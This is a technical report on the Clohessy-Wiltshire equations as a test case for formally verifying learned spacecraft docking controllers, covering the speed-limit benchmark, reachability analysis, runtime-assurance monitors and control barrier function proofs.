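# Clohessy-Wiltshire dynamics as a test case for verifying learned spacecraft docking controllers

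## The docking task and what it means to verify a learned controller

The Clohessy-Wiltshire (CW) equations are a linear model of how one spacecraft moves relative to a nearby one in a circular orbit. W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire published them in 1960 in a paper on guidance for satellite rendezvous, and engineers still use them to plan approaches and dockings. Because the coefficients are constant, a short program can use a spacecraft's present state and thrust to calculate where it will be one second from now. Computer scientists who want to prove that a neural network controls a machine safely need to be able to calculate the machine's motion, and docking under the CW equations is now one of their standard test problems.

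In the docking task, a spacecraft called the deputy uses thrusters to approach a passive target called the chief, which only follows its orbit. Engineers describe the deputy's position in Hill's frame, a set of axes centred on the chief and turning with its orbit. The x-axis points away from Earth, the y-axis along the chief's direction of motion, and the z-axis out of the orbital plane.

The US Naval Research Laboratory has already run a learned controller on a robot aboard the International Space Station, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*. Samantha Chapin, a roboticist on the team, hopes to try the method next on a small free-flying satellite. She considers docking a foundational manoeuvre.

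### The benchmark

Most of the verification work uses a task that Umberto Ravaioli and colleagues published in 2022 in a collection of aerospace problems for reinforcement learning. In the two-dimensional version, the deputy stays in the orbital plane. The deputy has a mass of 12 kg and can thrust with up to 1 newton in either direction along x and along y, so one second of full thrust on one axis changes its velocity by 0.083 m/s. The chief's mean motion n, its average angular rate around the orbit, is 0.001027 rad/s, so one orbit takes about 102 minutes.

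Once a second, the policy (the trained function that flies the deputy) takes in the measured position and velocity and returns two thrust values. The thrusters hold those values until the next command (a zero-order hold). *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes the original set-up, in which the deputy starts 150 m out and docks by entering a circle of radius 0.5 m around the chief. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

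On the way in, the deputy must obey a speed limit:

speed ≤ 0.2 m/s + 2n × (distance to the chief)

This allows 0.51 m/s at 150 m, 0.41 m/s at 100 m and almost exactly 0.2 m/s at the edge of the docking circle. A deputy that flew straight in from 150 m at the limit would need about seven and a half minutes. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, explain that the benchmark's designers chose the slope 2n because it relates to elliptical natural motion, the closed loops a deputy can follow around the chief with its thrusters off. On such an ellipse, centred on the chief, the deputy's speed never exceeds 2n times its distance from the chief, so it can coast without breaking the rule.

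Papers define docking differently, so their success rates should not be compared directly. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs work in three dimensions with a docking radius of 10 m, and measure the distance in the speed limit from that radius. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, use a radius of 20 m. Mandal and colleagues replace the 0.5 m circle with a 0.7 m square that just fits inside it, because their tools require straight edges.

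Under a policy that always keeps the speed limit, if the deputy reaches the chief, it arrives at about 0.2 m/s or slower. At 0.2 m/s, a 12 kg deputy has about a quarter of a joule of kinetic energy. This guarantee rules out a hard impact, but it is narrow. Both spacecraft are point masses, so gentle arrivals at the docking port and at a solar panel are identical in the model. The state does not include the deputy's orientation, and full thrust is available along both axes whichever way the vehicle points. The safety rule also does not limit fuel use or require the deputy to dock, so a deputy that stays motionless 100 m away forever satisfies it.

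### Training, and why good runs are not a proof

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error in a simulator. The network starts by issuing roughly random commands. After each command, the simulator computes the next state and returns a number, the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that commands that led to a higher total reward become more likely. Most of the docking studies use the algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs run it for 5 million steps per policy.

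Everything the designer wants has to go into that one number. Their reward has six parts:

- a gain for getting closer to the chief
- a charge for fuel, at 0.01 per m/s of velocity change
- a charge for speeding, at 0.01 per m/s above the limit, at every step
- a charge of 0.01 for every step that passes
- 1 point for docking
- minus 1 point for arriving too fast

The speed limit is enforced here only by a small penalty. Suppose the deputy covers 100 m at 0.5 m/s where the limit is 0.4 m/s. It loses 0.2 for speeding for 200 seconds but saves 0.5 by arriving 50 seconds sooner, so it scores better by breaking the limit. A designer can increase the penalty, as the 2022 ablation study did. In its versions with a safety penalty, every step over the limit was penalized by at least 0.1. A larger penalty makes violations less attractive, but no penalty can guarantee that the network will obey the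 limit.

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained networks of seven sizes and tested each in simulation from 4,000 random starting points. The spacecraft started at rest, with x and y between −10 and 10 m, and each run lasted at most 2,000 steps.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Safe runs (%) | Runs that docked (%) | Average steps to dock |
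|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100 | 10 | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11 | 100 | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30 | 100 | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5 | 100 | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100 | 99 | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92 | 100 | 51 |

Every network except the smallest docks easily, succeeding in at least 99% of runs. Safety does not consistently improve or worsen with network size. The share of safe runs falls from 100% for the smallest network to 11%, then to 5% at 32 neurons, returns to 100% at 64 and slips again at 200. The smallest network is safe mostly because it makes little progress toward docking.

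A safety rate of 5% means that 95% of runs broke the speed limit at some moment, perhaps by very little, not that 95% ended in a crash. The faster networks also have to fly close to the limit. A random start in that square is about 7.7 m from the chief on average, so docking in 50 seconds takes an average speed of 0.15 m/s, where the limit is between 0.20 and 0.23 m/s. Small differences between networks then decide whether a run counts as safe. The table also has only one row per size, and training results depend heavily on the random seed, so chance may account for the jumps as much as size does. Even so, someone choosing a network can't infer its safety rate from its docking rate or its number of neurons.

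The 64-neuron network had no failures in 4,000 test runs, which supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,300. This bound doesn't rule out failures, and it applies only to starts drawn in the same way as the test starts. Results can change with the starting region. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, tested the network that an annual verification competition uses for this task. It was safe in every run that began in a box with x and y between 70 and 120 m, but in only 95.2% of 1,000 runs that began on a circle of radius 130 m. One of their own policies did worse from the box, where it was safe in 75.9% of runs, than from the circle, where it was safe in 96.0%.

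### What there is to prove

Keeping the speed limit is a *safety* property, and docking is a *liveness* property. A safety property requires that a bad state never occurs, so one finite run that ends in a bad state refutes it. A liveness property requires that a good state, such as arrival in the docking region, eventually occurs. No finite run refutes liveness, since a deputy that is still outside the region after 2,000 steps might dock on the next one. A mission would want both properties, a combination that Mandal and colleagues call reach-while-avoid.

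A state can obey the safety limit and still make a later violation unavoidable, just as a car can be at a legal distance from a wall but moving too fast to stop. A safety proof therefore relies on a smaller set of states, called a *controlled invariant set*, in which every state has some thrust within the ±1 N bounds that keeps the deputy inside the set. Definitions in the literature differ. The definition in the 2022 ablation study requires only that some command lead to a next state that obeys the constraints, which protects the deputy for a single step. Kresse and colleagues also require the next state to lie in the set and the motion between commands to be safe, so the guarantee can be repeated indefinitely.

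A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to every state and satisfies conditions that a program can check one step at a time. For instance, the number might be low at all starting states and high at all unsafe ones, and fall with every step until the deputy docks. If those conditions hold throughout the region of interest, they prove without simulation that no trajectory from a starting state can reach an unsafe one.

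The *reachable set* contains all states that the deputy can occupy at a given time, from a given set of starting states, with the policy in control. Computing it exactly is impossible for sufficiently general systems, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. If the shape contains no unsafe states, no trajectory reaches one. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the policy may be unsafe or the shape may just be too loose. Kresse and colleagues got an inconclusive result for a policy that was safe in all 1,000 test runs from the circle. Their tool could not certify it until they changed the policy's command in five small cells of the state space. Those cells may have held rare failures that sampling missed, or no failures at all.

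A reachability proof, like a simulation, covers only the starting states included in it. One policy passed verification unmodified for starts in the 70–120 m box, but broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs from the 130 m circle. Both results are correct because they cover different sets of starting states.

### Verifying the policy or verifying a monitor

So far, the proofs have been about the policy itself. An older and in many ways easier alternative is *runtime assurance*, a monitor between the policy and the thrusters that checks each command during operation and changes or replaces it when needed to keep the spacecraft safe. A simplex monitor switches to a backup controller, a simple control law that engineers have analysed in advance. A filter looks for the safe command closest to the policy's original command.

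Unlike a theorem about a policy, a theorem about a monitor does not depend on the network's weights. It guarantees that the deputy stays safe whatever commands the policy sends, even random ones. A safe system may therefore contain an unsafe policy. In the 2022 ablation study, Hamilton and colleagues trained ten policies for 2D docking with a simplex monitor active and no penalty for triggering it. The policies docked in 92% of evaluation runs with the monitor on, but only 34% with it off. They had learned to rely on the monitor to dock. Not every training setup produced this reliance. In the 3D task, with a penalty whenever the monitor intervened, the rates were 89% with the monitor and 92% without it.

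Which proof is more useful depends on whether the policy will be retrained and what can run on board. A proof about the policy applies to one set of weights, and any retraining voids it, but the verified network can fly without a safety calculation on board. A proof about a monitor still holds after the policy is retrained, which is a large practical advantage while the policy is changing. However, the monitor has to run on the spacecraft, on time and with good measurements, and its proof usually covers only safety. A monitor that holds the deputy still at 100 m for the rest of the mission still meets the safety requirement. Guaranteeing docking requires analysing the policy and the monitor together.

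### What a proof is about

One rule governs both kinds of result. A proof holds for the model, and it reaches the spacecraft only as far as someone has bounded the model's error. Write f for the CW model's prediction of the next state from the present state s and the thrust u. The real next state is

s′ = f(s, u) + w

where w collects everything the model leaves out. A proof that assumes w = 0 says nothing certain about real hardware, even if w is tiny. Suppose the missing effects add 0.001 m/s to the speed in one step. For a deputy flying 0.05 m/s below the limit that is harmless. For one flying exactly at the limit, which most invariant sets permit, it is a violation.

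Showing that the error in a single step is small is also not enough, because errors add up over an approach of several hundred steps and the policy reacts to each of them. A sound proof sets a bound W and shows that the deputy stays in the invariant set whenever the error w at each step is no larger than W. The guarantee then holds for any spacecraft whose true errors stay within W. Finding a valid W requires studying the orbital mechanics and hardware rather than the neural network.

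## The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations and the properties that proofs use

The model error w includes all the effects that the derivation of the CW equations omits, so a proof based on this model can later fail if any of the derivation's assumptions does not hold.

Much of the mathematics dates from 1878, when the astronomer George William Hill published a theory of the Moon's motion under the pull of the Earth and the Sun. According to *Hill RAS*, a page in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive, Hill replaced polar coordinates on fixed axes with rectangular coordinates on moving axes, which gave the differential equations a simple algebraic form. Clohessy and Wiltshire used such axes for a pair of satellites in 1960. Names vary as a result: Carroll (2019), in *The Delicate Dance of Orbital Rendezvous*, calls the differential equations Hill's and their solution Clohessy-Wiltshire, while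 most verification papers use "Clohessy-Wiltshire" for both.

### From gravity to linear equations

Let R be the vector from the Earth's centre to the chief, and ρ = (x, y, z) the vector from the chief to the deputy. The chief only falls:

R̈ = −μR/|R|³

Two dots mean a second derivative in time, so R̈ is an acceleration, and μ is the Earth's mass times the gravitational constant. The deputy is at R + ρ, has mass m and adds a thrust F:

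R̈ + ρ̈ = −μ(R + ρ)/|R + ρ|³ + F/m

These two lines already contain several assumptions. The Earth pulls as if all its mass were at its centre, which is true of a perfect sphere. Air drag, sunlight and third bodies have no effect on either spacecraft. The deputy's mass stays constant while it burns propellant, and the deputy does not affect the chief's motion. *Comparison of Forced and Unforced Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (2025) numbers its assumptions as they enter the derivation and defends constant mass as reasonable for short missions that use little fuel.

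Subtracting the first line from the second gives ρ̈, the deputy's acceleration relative to the chief. It depends only on the thrust and on the difference between gravity at the deputy and at the chief.

Hill's frame turns, so an observer in it measures a different acceleration. If the frame has angular velocity ω, then

ρ̈ (fixed axes) = ρ̈ (turning axes) + 2ω × ρ̇ + ω × (ω × ρ) + ω̇ × ρ

The added terms are the Coriolis term, the centrifugal term, and a term that appears only while the rate of turning changes. We assume that the chief's orbit is circular, so the frame turns at a constant rate n, the last term vanishes, |R| stays fixed, and n² = μ/|R|³. On an eccentric orbit, the chief moves faster when it is closer to the Earth, so the coefficients of the final equations would vary with time.

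One obstacle remains, the cube in the denominator. Assume that the separation is small compared with the orbital radius. A binomial expansion, which Cliff (1998), in *Clohessy-Wiltshire Analysis*, writes out in full, gives to first order

1/|R + ρ|³ ≈ (1/|R|³)(1 − 3x/|R|)

Only x appears, because a small step sideways barely changes the distance to the Earth's centre. After dropping every product of two small quantities, the difference in gravity comes to (2n²x, −n²y, −n²z). The centrifugal term contributes (n²x, n²y, 0). Along y the two cancel exactly, and along x they add up to 3n²x, which Carroll calls the tidal term. With the Coriolis term included, the CW equations are:

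ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + F_x/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m

z̈ = −n²z + F_z/m

*Comparison of Forced and Unforced Rendezvous* also assumes that both spacecraft share an orbital plane. The two-dimensional benchmark requires this assumption, but the equations above require only that z be small.

The benchmark's mean motion corresponds to an orbital radius of about 7,230 km, or an altitude of about 850 km. At 150 m the separation is 1/48,000 of that radius, so the discarded terms are tiny at docking range. *Mission-Centric Requirements Analysis of Model Predictive Control in Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2026) describes the expected mismatch from all these assumptions as negligible in the three operations it studies. Negligible mismatch is a sensible standard for a controller that keeps correcting itself, but a proof still requires the bound W.

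### Coasting, drift and closed ellipses

For motion in the orbital plane, the state is s = (x, y, ẋ, ẏ) and the thrust is u = (F_x, F_y), so the equations become ṡ = As + Bu. Each row of the table gives the rate of change of one state variable as a weighted sum of the state and thrust components. The first four columns of weights form A and the last two form B.

| Rate of change of | x | y | ẋ | ẏ | F_x | F_y |
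|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ẋ | 3n² | 0 | 0 | 2n | 1/m | 0 |
| ẏ | 0 | 0 | −2n | 0 | 0 | 1/m |

The entries of A do not depend on time or on the state. The y column of A is all zeros, so adding a constant to y, the position along the orbit, does not change the dynamics.

The eigenvalues of A determine how the deputy can move while coasting, with its thrusters off. They are the values λ for which the state can evolve in proportion to e^(λt), and here they satisfy λ²(λ² + n²) = 0. The pair λ = ±i·n produces an oscillation with a period of one orbit. The double root λ = 0 allows the deputy to stay at rest anywhere on the y-axis, ahead of the chief or behind it. Because this double root has only one independent eigenvector, it also produces a motion that grows linearly with time, but no coasting motion grows exponentially.

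Write θ = nt for the angle the chief has covered since the start, and give initial values a subscript 0. The solution for a coasting deputy is:

x(t) = (4 − 3 cos θ)x₀ + (1/n)(sin θ)ẋ₀ + (2/n)(1 − cos θ)ẏ₀

y(t) = y₀ − 6(θ − sin θ)x₀ − (2/n)(1 − cos θ)ẋ₀ + (1/n)(4 sin θ − 3θ)ẏ₀

z(t) = z₀ cos θ + (1/n)(sin θ)ż₀

The only two terms with θ outside a sine or cosine are in the formula for y. They add up to −(6nx₀ + 3ẏ₀)t, which is the along-track drift.

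The cause is Kepler's third law, by which a larger orbit takes longer. A deputy that hovers 100 m above the chief and then switches off its thrusters is moving slightly too fast for a circular orbit at that height. It climbs, takes longer to go round, and is 3.8 km behind the chief after one orbit. A deputy on a circular orbit 100 m above the chief's would fall behind by 0.94 km per orbit. Carroll recounts that James McDivitt ran into this effect on the Gemini IV flight of 1965, when he kept pointing the spacecraft at a spent booster and thrusting towards it, and the booster seemed to move away.

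The drift vanishes when

ẏ₀ = −2n·x₀

A deputy that meets this condition has the same orbital period as the chief, and it comes back to where it started once per orbit. Its path is an ellipse twice as long along y as along x:

x = A cos(θ + φ), y = −2A sin(θ + φ) + C

Here A (now a length) sets the size of the path, φ sets the starting point, and C sets the offset along the track. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* (2026) lists this path among its reference trajectories as a way to circle and inspect a target, in theory without using fuel.

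These ellipses account for the slope of the benchmark's speed limit. For an ellipse centred on the chief (C = 0), a line of algebra gives

(2n × distance)² − speed² = 15n²A² sin²(θ + φ)

The right-hand side is never negative, so a deputy coasting on such an ellipse keeps the limit. It is zero when the deputy passes directly above or below the chief, so 2n is the smallest slope that works for all centred ellipses without the 0.2 m/s allowance. A deputy on an off-centre ellipse can break the limit. If the tip of the ellipse touches the chief, the deputy arrives there at a speed of nA, which is too fast if A is more than about 195 m.

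### What a proof gains from these equations

The most useful property is an exact one-step map. When the thrusters hold a command for one second, the next state is a constant matrix times the current state plus another constant matrix times the thrust. *A Hybrid Perspective on Suboptimal Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) gives the full state matrix and the integral for the thrust matrix. In the benchmark, one second of full thrust along x moves the deputy 4.2 cm, increases ẋ by 0.083 m/s and reduces ẏ by 0.00009 m/s. A verifier computes both matrices once and reuses them at every step. Some simulators, such as the one in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), instead use forward Euler steps, which are only approximate.

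The map also keeps a set convex when every state in it receives the same thrust. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and under equal thrust the map sends straight segments to straight segments. A box of starting states therefore becomes a slanted box with flat sides. In the four-dimensional planar problem, a box has 16 corners, and a tool can compute the slanted box exactly by mapping only those corners. If all 16 mapped corners satisfy a linear limit, so does every other point in the slanted box.

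An error in the deputy's state grows the same way wherever the deputy is. If two deputies receive the same thrust commands, the difference between their states follows the coasting formulas, whatever those commands are. An error of 1 cm/s in ẏ grows to 0.4 m of along-track error after 40 seconds and 184 m after one orbit, whether the deputy starts 10 m or 100 m from the chief. In a nonlinear model, an analyst would have to recompute that growth along each trajectory. Motion planners rely on the same property. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) computes the result of a sequence of burns by adding the effects of the individual burns.

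The z equation is that of a forced harmonic oscillator and involves neither x nor y, as *Switching Structure and Finite-Event Optima for One-Orbit Minimum-Fuel In-Plane HCW Maneuvers* (2026) notes, so out-of-plane motion separates from in-plane motion. This splits a six-variable problem into one with four variables and one with two, which considerably reduces computing time for the many set-based methods that slow down steeply as dimension grows. The safety rule can couple the two problems again. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), the three-dimensional speed limit compares the length of the whole velocity vector with the whole distance, which ties z back to x and y. The same paper also limits each velocity component separately, and those limits keep the problems separate.

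Finally, the Coriolis term does no work. It always acts at right angles to the velocity, so it turns the deputy without speeding it up or slowing it down. Only the tidal term changes the speed of a deputy coasting in the plane, and from this Carroll derives a conserved energy. In this report's axes, the quantity that stays constant is

v² − 3n²x²

where v is the speed. A short safety proof follows. Suppose that v² ≤ 0.04 + 3n²x² (in m²/s²) at the moment the thrusters go off. Because v² − 3n²x² is constant, the inequality holds from then on. With r for the distance to the chief, 0.04 + 3n²x² is never more than (0.2 + 2nr)², which is the square of the speed limit. So the deputy can coast for as long as it likes without breaking the rule, and the argument covers every instant, including those between commands.

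These states form a controlled invariant set, and the deputy stays inside it without thrust. The set includes every state with a speed of 0.2 m/s or less. Directly above the chief at 100 m, it extends to 0.27 m/s, while the rule allows 0.41 m/s. Above 0.27 m/s there, the energy argument no longer shows that the deputy will obey the rule, and a proof may have to show that it can brake in time. A deputy coasting within the speed limit can also drift kilometres away.

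### How much orbital mechanics the benchmark tests

Not very much, if the test is short. Here are the accelerations on the benchmark's deputy when it is 100 m above the chief, with their effects over 40 seconds if each stayed constant:

| Source | Acceleration (m/s²) | Velocity change in 40 s (m/s) | Displacement in 40 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full thrust on one axis | 0.083 | 3.3 | 67 |
| Coriolis term, flying at the speed limit | 0.00083 | 0.033 | 0.67 |
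| Tidal term | 0.00032 | 0.013 | 0.25 |

Thrust exceeds the tidal term by a factor of about 260 and the Coriolis term by a factor of about 100. The deputy needs less than 4 of its 1,000 millinewtons of thrust to hover at that position. The tidal term would match full thrust only at a height of about 26 km.

The test in the annual verification competition, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), lasts 40 seconds. In that time the chief covers 2.4 degrees of its orbit, and a deputy that starts at rest 100 m above it and coasts will rise 25 cm and fall 7 mm behind. Over this period the plant is therefore very close to a *double integrator*, a mass in empty space where thrust accumulates into velocity and velocity into position.

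The competition's starting states support the same conclusion. They have x and y between 70 and 106 m and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. In the worst corner of this range, the deputy is 99 m from the chief, heading straight for it, and only 0.007 m/s below the speed limit. If it coasted, it would exceed the limit after about 11 seconds, mainly because the limit falls as it gets closer. One second of full thrust on both axes slows it by 0.12 m/s. The outcome therefore depends on whether the network brakes soon enough, and the test measures how well a tool can follow the network's decisions through 40 steps.

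The model still has to include the orbital terms. Over 40 seconds the tidal term can change a velocity by 0.013 m/s, nearly twice the margin in that corner, so a proof that left it out would be unsound. The terms are linear, so including them adds almost no work to the proof.

Over a whole approach, the extra terms in the CW equations can change whether the deputy reaches the chief. If the thrusters fail on a deputy that is 100 m directly below the chief and rising towards it at 0.2 m/s, a double-integrator model has it reach the chief after 500 seconds. Under the CW equations, it is then still 43 m below and 37 m behind, and it soon starts to sink without having reached the chief's altitude. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* describes the radial approach as standard for docking with space stations because it minimizes the risk of collision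 if a thruster fails, an advantage that a 40-second test is too short to show.

Orbital effects depend on distance as well as time. Carroll calculates that an astronaut who pushes off at 1 m/s straight towards her ship misses it by 1 m from 30 m away, and by about 21 m if she starts 100 m ahead and 100 m above. The miss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a policy trained to dock from a few metres away has hardly any orbital mechanics to learn.

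A lower thrust limit or longer runs would make orbital effects matter more in the benchmark without changing the equations. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs also trained policies with thrust limited to 0.1 N, and for these the Coriolis term at 100 m can reach a tenth of the thrust on one axis. A run of 2,000 steps covers a third of an orbit. Success on the 40-second version shows that a tool can handle the network, but not that its enclosures stay tight while drift builds up over half an hour.

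### Why the closed loop is still nonlinear

These properties all describe the plant, which is the spacecraft without its controller. Most do not carry over directly once a policy chooses the thrust.

The image of a box was convex and flat-sided because every state in the box received the same thrust. A neural network gives neighbouring states slightly different thrusts, so the image has curved sides, and a tool has to enclose it in a simpler shape. Thrust limits bend the image further, because thrust stops growing in proportion to the error once a command reaches 1 N. The network in the competition has tanh neurons and limits thrust with a smooth tanh function instead of a hard cut-off.

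Verification can therefore be hard even when the plant is linear. CORA, one of the competing tools, ran for 95 seconds on the docking task without returning a verdict. Sasaki and colleagues report that the reachable set it computes grows explosively over time, although the simulated runs look stable. Since coasting has no exponentially growing motion, the growth most likely comes from repeatedly enclosing the network's output.

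Some researchers choose a policy that suits the plant. Kresse and colleagues use networks that divide the state space into small cells and return one fixed thrust for each cell. They cut every box of states along the cell boundaries, so each piece receives a single thrust and a linear map describes its motion. They then enclose the result in an axis-aligned box, which is faster to handle but slightly too large. Mandal and colleagues switched from tanh neurons to ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and so is its combination with a linear plant. Solvers such as Marabou, the network verifier they used, accept this form.

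The remaining constraint, the speed limit, is neither linear nor convex. For example, a deputy 100 m ahead of the chief and another 100 m behind it, both moving along y at 0.4 m/s, are within the limit. The state halfway between them is at the chief's position with a speed of 0.4 m/s, which is twice the limit there. Checking only the corners of a box of states therefore doesn't prove that the whole box is safe.

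Mandal and colleagues get around this by replacing the length of each vector in the rule with the vector's largest projection onto 400 fixed directions around the full circle. They round the speed up and the distance down, so no unsafe state is classified as safe. Little precision is lost. At 100 m, they reject only those safe states that are within about 0.00002 m/s of the limit.

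## Barrier functions: proving that braking can always keep the speed limit

The energy argument covers only deputies that are slow enough to coast. For faster ones, a proof must show that whenever the deputy is about to break the speed limit, some thrust within ±1 N prevents it.

A *control barrier function* reduces this task to an inequality. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and that some admissible thrust can always keep non-negative. For the speed limit, the natural choice is the part of the limit that the deputy is not using:

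h = 0.2 + 2n·r − v

Here r is the deputy's distance to the chief in metres, and v is its speed in metres per second. A deputy with h = 0.05 is flying 0.05 m/s below the limit.

### From a safe set to a thrust command

As the deputy moves, h changes continuously, so it cannot become negative without first reaching zero. If its rate of change ḣ is at least zero whenever h is zero, the deputy stays safe. This is the core of a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942. A controller that acted only at h = 0 would have to intervene abruptly, so designers impose a condition on the whole safe set:

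ḣ ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the positive constant γ. With γ = 0.1 per second, a deputy that is 0.1 m/s below the limit may use up its margin at up to 0.01 m/s per second. The permitted rate shrinks with h and reaches zero at h = 0. Many papers replace γh with a general increasing function α(h), but the idea is the same.

Thrust enters the CW equations linearly, so ḣ is also linear in the thrust. At any given state, the condition therefore allows every thrust on one side of a straight line. A filter looks for the allowed thrust closest to the policy's command by solving a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints:

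minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to ḣ ≥ −γh, |F_x| ≤ 1 N and |F_y| ≤ 1 N

If the policy's command already meets the constraints, it passes unchanged. The problem is quick to solve because the set of allowed thrusts is convex. Parikh, van Wijk and Majji (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Satellite Servicing with Control Barrier Functions*, consider this speed especially attractive near other spacecraft, where on-board computing power is scarce.

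In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) put a filter of this kind around four policies trained to inspect a chief. The filter enforced the benchmark's speed limit and five other constraints, and the policies had been trained without any of them. Quadrotors then flew scaled-down copies of the simulated orbits in a caged flight area, where the policies and the filter worked despite real-world disturbances.

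### The speed-limit proof

The derivative of h has two parts:

ḣ = 2n·ṙ − v̇

The rate of change of the speed is v̇ = (ẋẍ + ẏÿ)/v. Substituting the CW equations gives

ẋẍ + ẏÿ = 3n²xẋ + 2nẋẏ − 2nẋẏ + (ẋF_x + ẏF_y)/m

The two Coriolis terms cancel, which leaves

ḣ = 2n·ṙ − 3n²xẋ/v − (ẋF_x + ẏF_y)/(m·v)

Each term now has a simple bound. The distance cannot shrink faster than the deputy flies, so ṙ ≥ −v. Since |ẋ| ≤ v, the tidal term is never below −3n²·|x|. A thrust of F_max = 1 N directly against the velocity always fits within the thrust limits, and it makes the last term equal to F_max/m. Under full braking, then,

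ḣ ≥ F_max/m − 2n·v − 3n²·|x|

So full braking keeps the speed limit whenever thrust divided by mass is at least 2n·v + 3n²·|x|. The 2n·v term accounts for the limit falling as the deputy gets closer, and the 3n²·|x| term accounts for the tidal acceleration, which may be speeding the deputy up.

A deputy flying exactly at the limit has speed v = 0.2 + 2n·r. Since |x| ≤ r, it needs a deceleration of at most 0.4n + 7n²·r to stay within the limit. Full thrust provides 0.0833 m/s².

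| Distance to the chief | Speed limit (m/s) | Braking needed, at most (m/s²) | Available braking ÷ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00041 | 203 |
| 100 m | 0.41 | 0.00115 | 72.5 |
| 1 km | 2.25 | 0.0078 | 10.7 |
| 10 km | 20.7 | 0.0742 | 1.1 |
| 11.2 km | 23.3 | 0.0833 | 1.0 |

At 100 m the thrusters can brake about 70 times as hard as necessary, and the argument holds out to about 11.2 km. A deputy below the limit needs less braking than one at the limit, so within that distance the quadratic program always has a solution, whatever γ the designer picks. The same bound covers three-dimensional motion. The function h has no derivative where v or r is zero, but this causes no problem because a deputy at rest is at least 0.2 m/s below the limit and the docking run ends before r reaches zero.

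The bound is also cautious, because its two worst cases never occur together. When a deputy directly above the chief flies straight down towards it, the tidal acceleration points up and helps it brake. In the plane, the hardest state is on the y-axis, flying straight at the chief, where the tidal term vanishes and the deputy needs a braking acceleration of only 2n·v. With this exact value, the margin at 100 m is a factor of 100 and the range is 19.7 km.

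We can use the formula for ḣ to work out the filter's action by hand. Suppose the deputy is 100 m behind the chief and approaching at 0.40 m/s, where the speed limit is 0.405 m/s. The policy outputs a thrust of 1 N forward and 0.3 N upward. With γ = 0.1 per second, the barrier condition requires the thrust along the direction of flight to be at most −0.0034 N. The filter therefore replaces the forward thrust with 0.0034 N of braking and leaves the upward thrust unchanged.

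The proof settles a question about the benchmark itself: within 11 km, no state that obeys the docking speed limit is beyond rescue. The small networks that often broke the limit in simulation had thrust to spare, so their failures came from the policies and not from an impossible task. (The argument does let the thrust change at every instant, and commands held for a full second need a separate proof.)

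The proof has two gaps at long range. First, the speed limit does not stop the deputy from leaving, and a deputy that flew outward from 150 m at the limit would pass 11.2 km after 31 minutes. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) adds a constraint that keeps the deputy within 1 km. Second, the proof assumes that the propellant never runs out. The deputy in that paper can change its velocity by 20 m/s in total, which is not enough to brake to a stop from the 23 m/s that the speed limit allows at 11.2 km.

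Their paper gives a version of the speed-limit condition. It caps each velocity component at 1 m/s, so the deputy can reach the speed limit only within about 750 m of the chief. By their formula, the worst state then requires 0.0080 m/s² of braking, about a tenth of what is available. The formula includes an allowance for the Coriolis term, but the cancellation makes that allowance unnecessary.

An earlier version, in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, contains a units error. It uses a steeper speed limit, with slope 4n, and distances up to 10 km, for which its lemma requires an acceleration of 0.29 m/s². The paper compares this acceleration with the maximum force of 1 N and concludes that the condition holds. For a 12 kg deputy, 1 N gives only 0.083 m/s², so the condition holds only to about 2.9 km. The paper's conclusion is still correct because it also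 caps each velocity component at 10 m/s, which keeps the deputy from reaching the speed limit at distances where the thrusters could not brake hard enough to stay within it.

### Position limits need room to stop

Suppose the deputy must stay at least 10 m from the chief. The function h = r − 10 does not work as a barrier because its derivative, ṙ, depends on velocity and not on thrust, so the quadratic program cannot change it by choosing a different thrust. A deputy 11 m away and closing at 1 m/s has h = 1, which counts as safe, but it needs 6 m to stop at full thrust and has only 1 m.

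Thrust affects velocity directly but position only through velocity. A constraint on position alone therefore has *relative degree two*, meaning that thrust first appears in the constraint's second time derivative. The speed limit has relative degree one, which is why its proof took only a few lines.

The remedy is to build the stopping distance into the barrier. A deputy that closes at speed c and can brake at a rate a needs a distance of c²/(2a) to stop. It can stop in time if that is no more than r − 10, which gives the barrier that Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs use:

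h = √(2a·(r − 10)) − c

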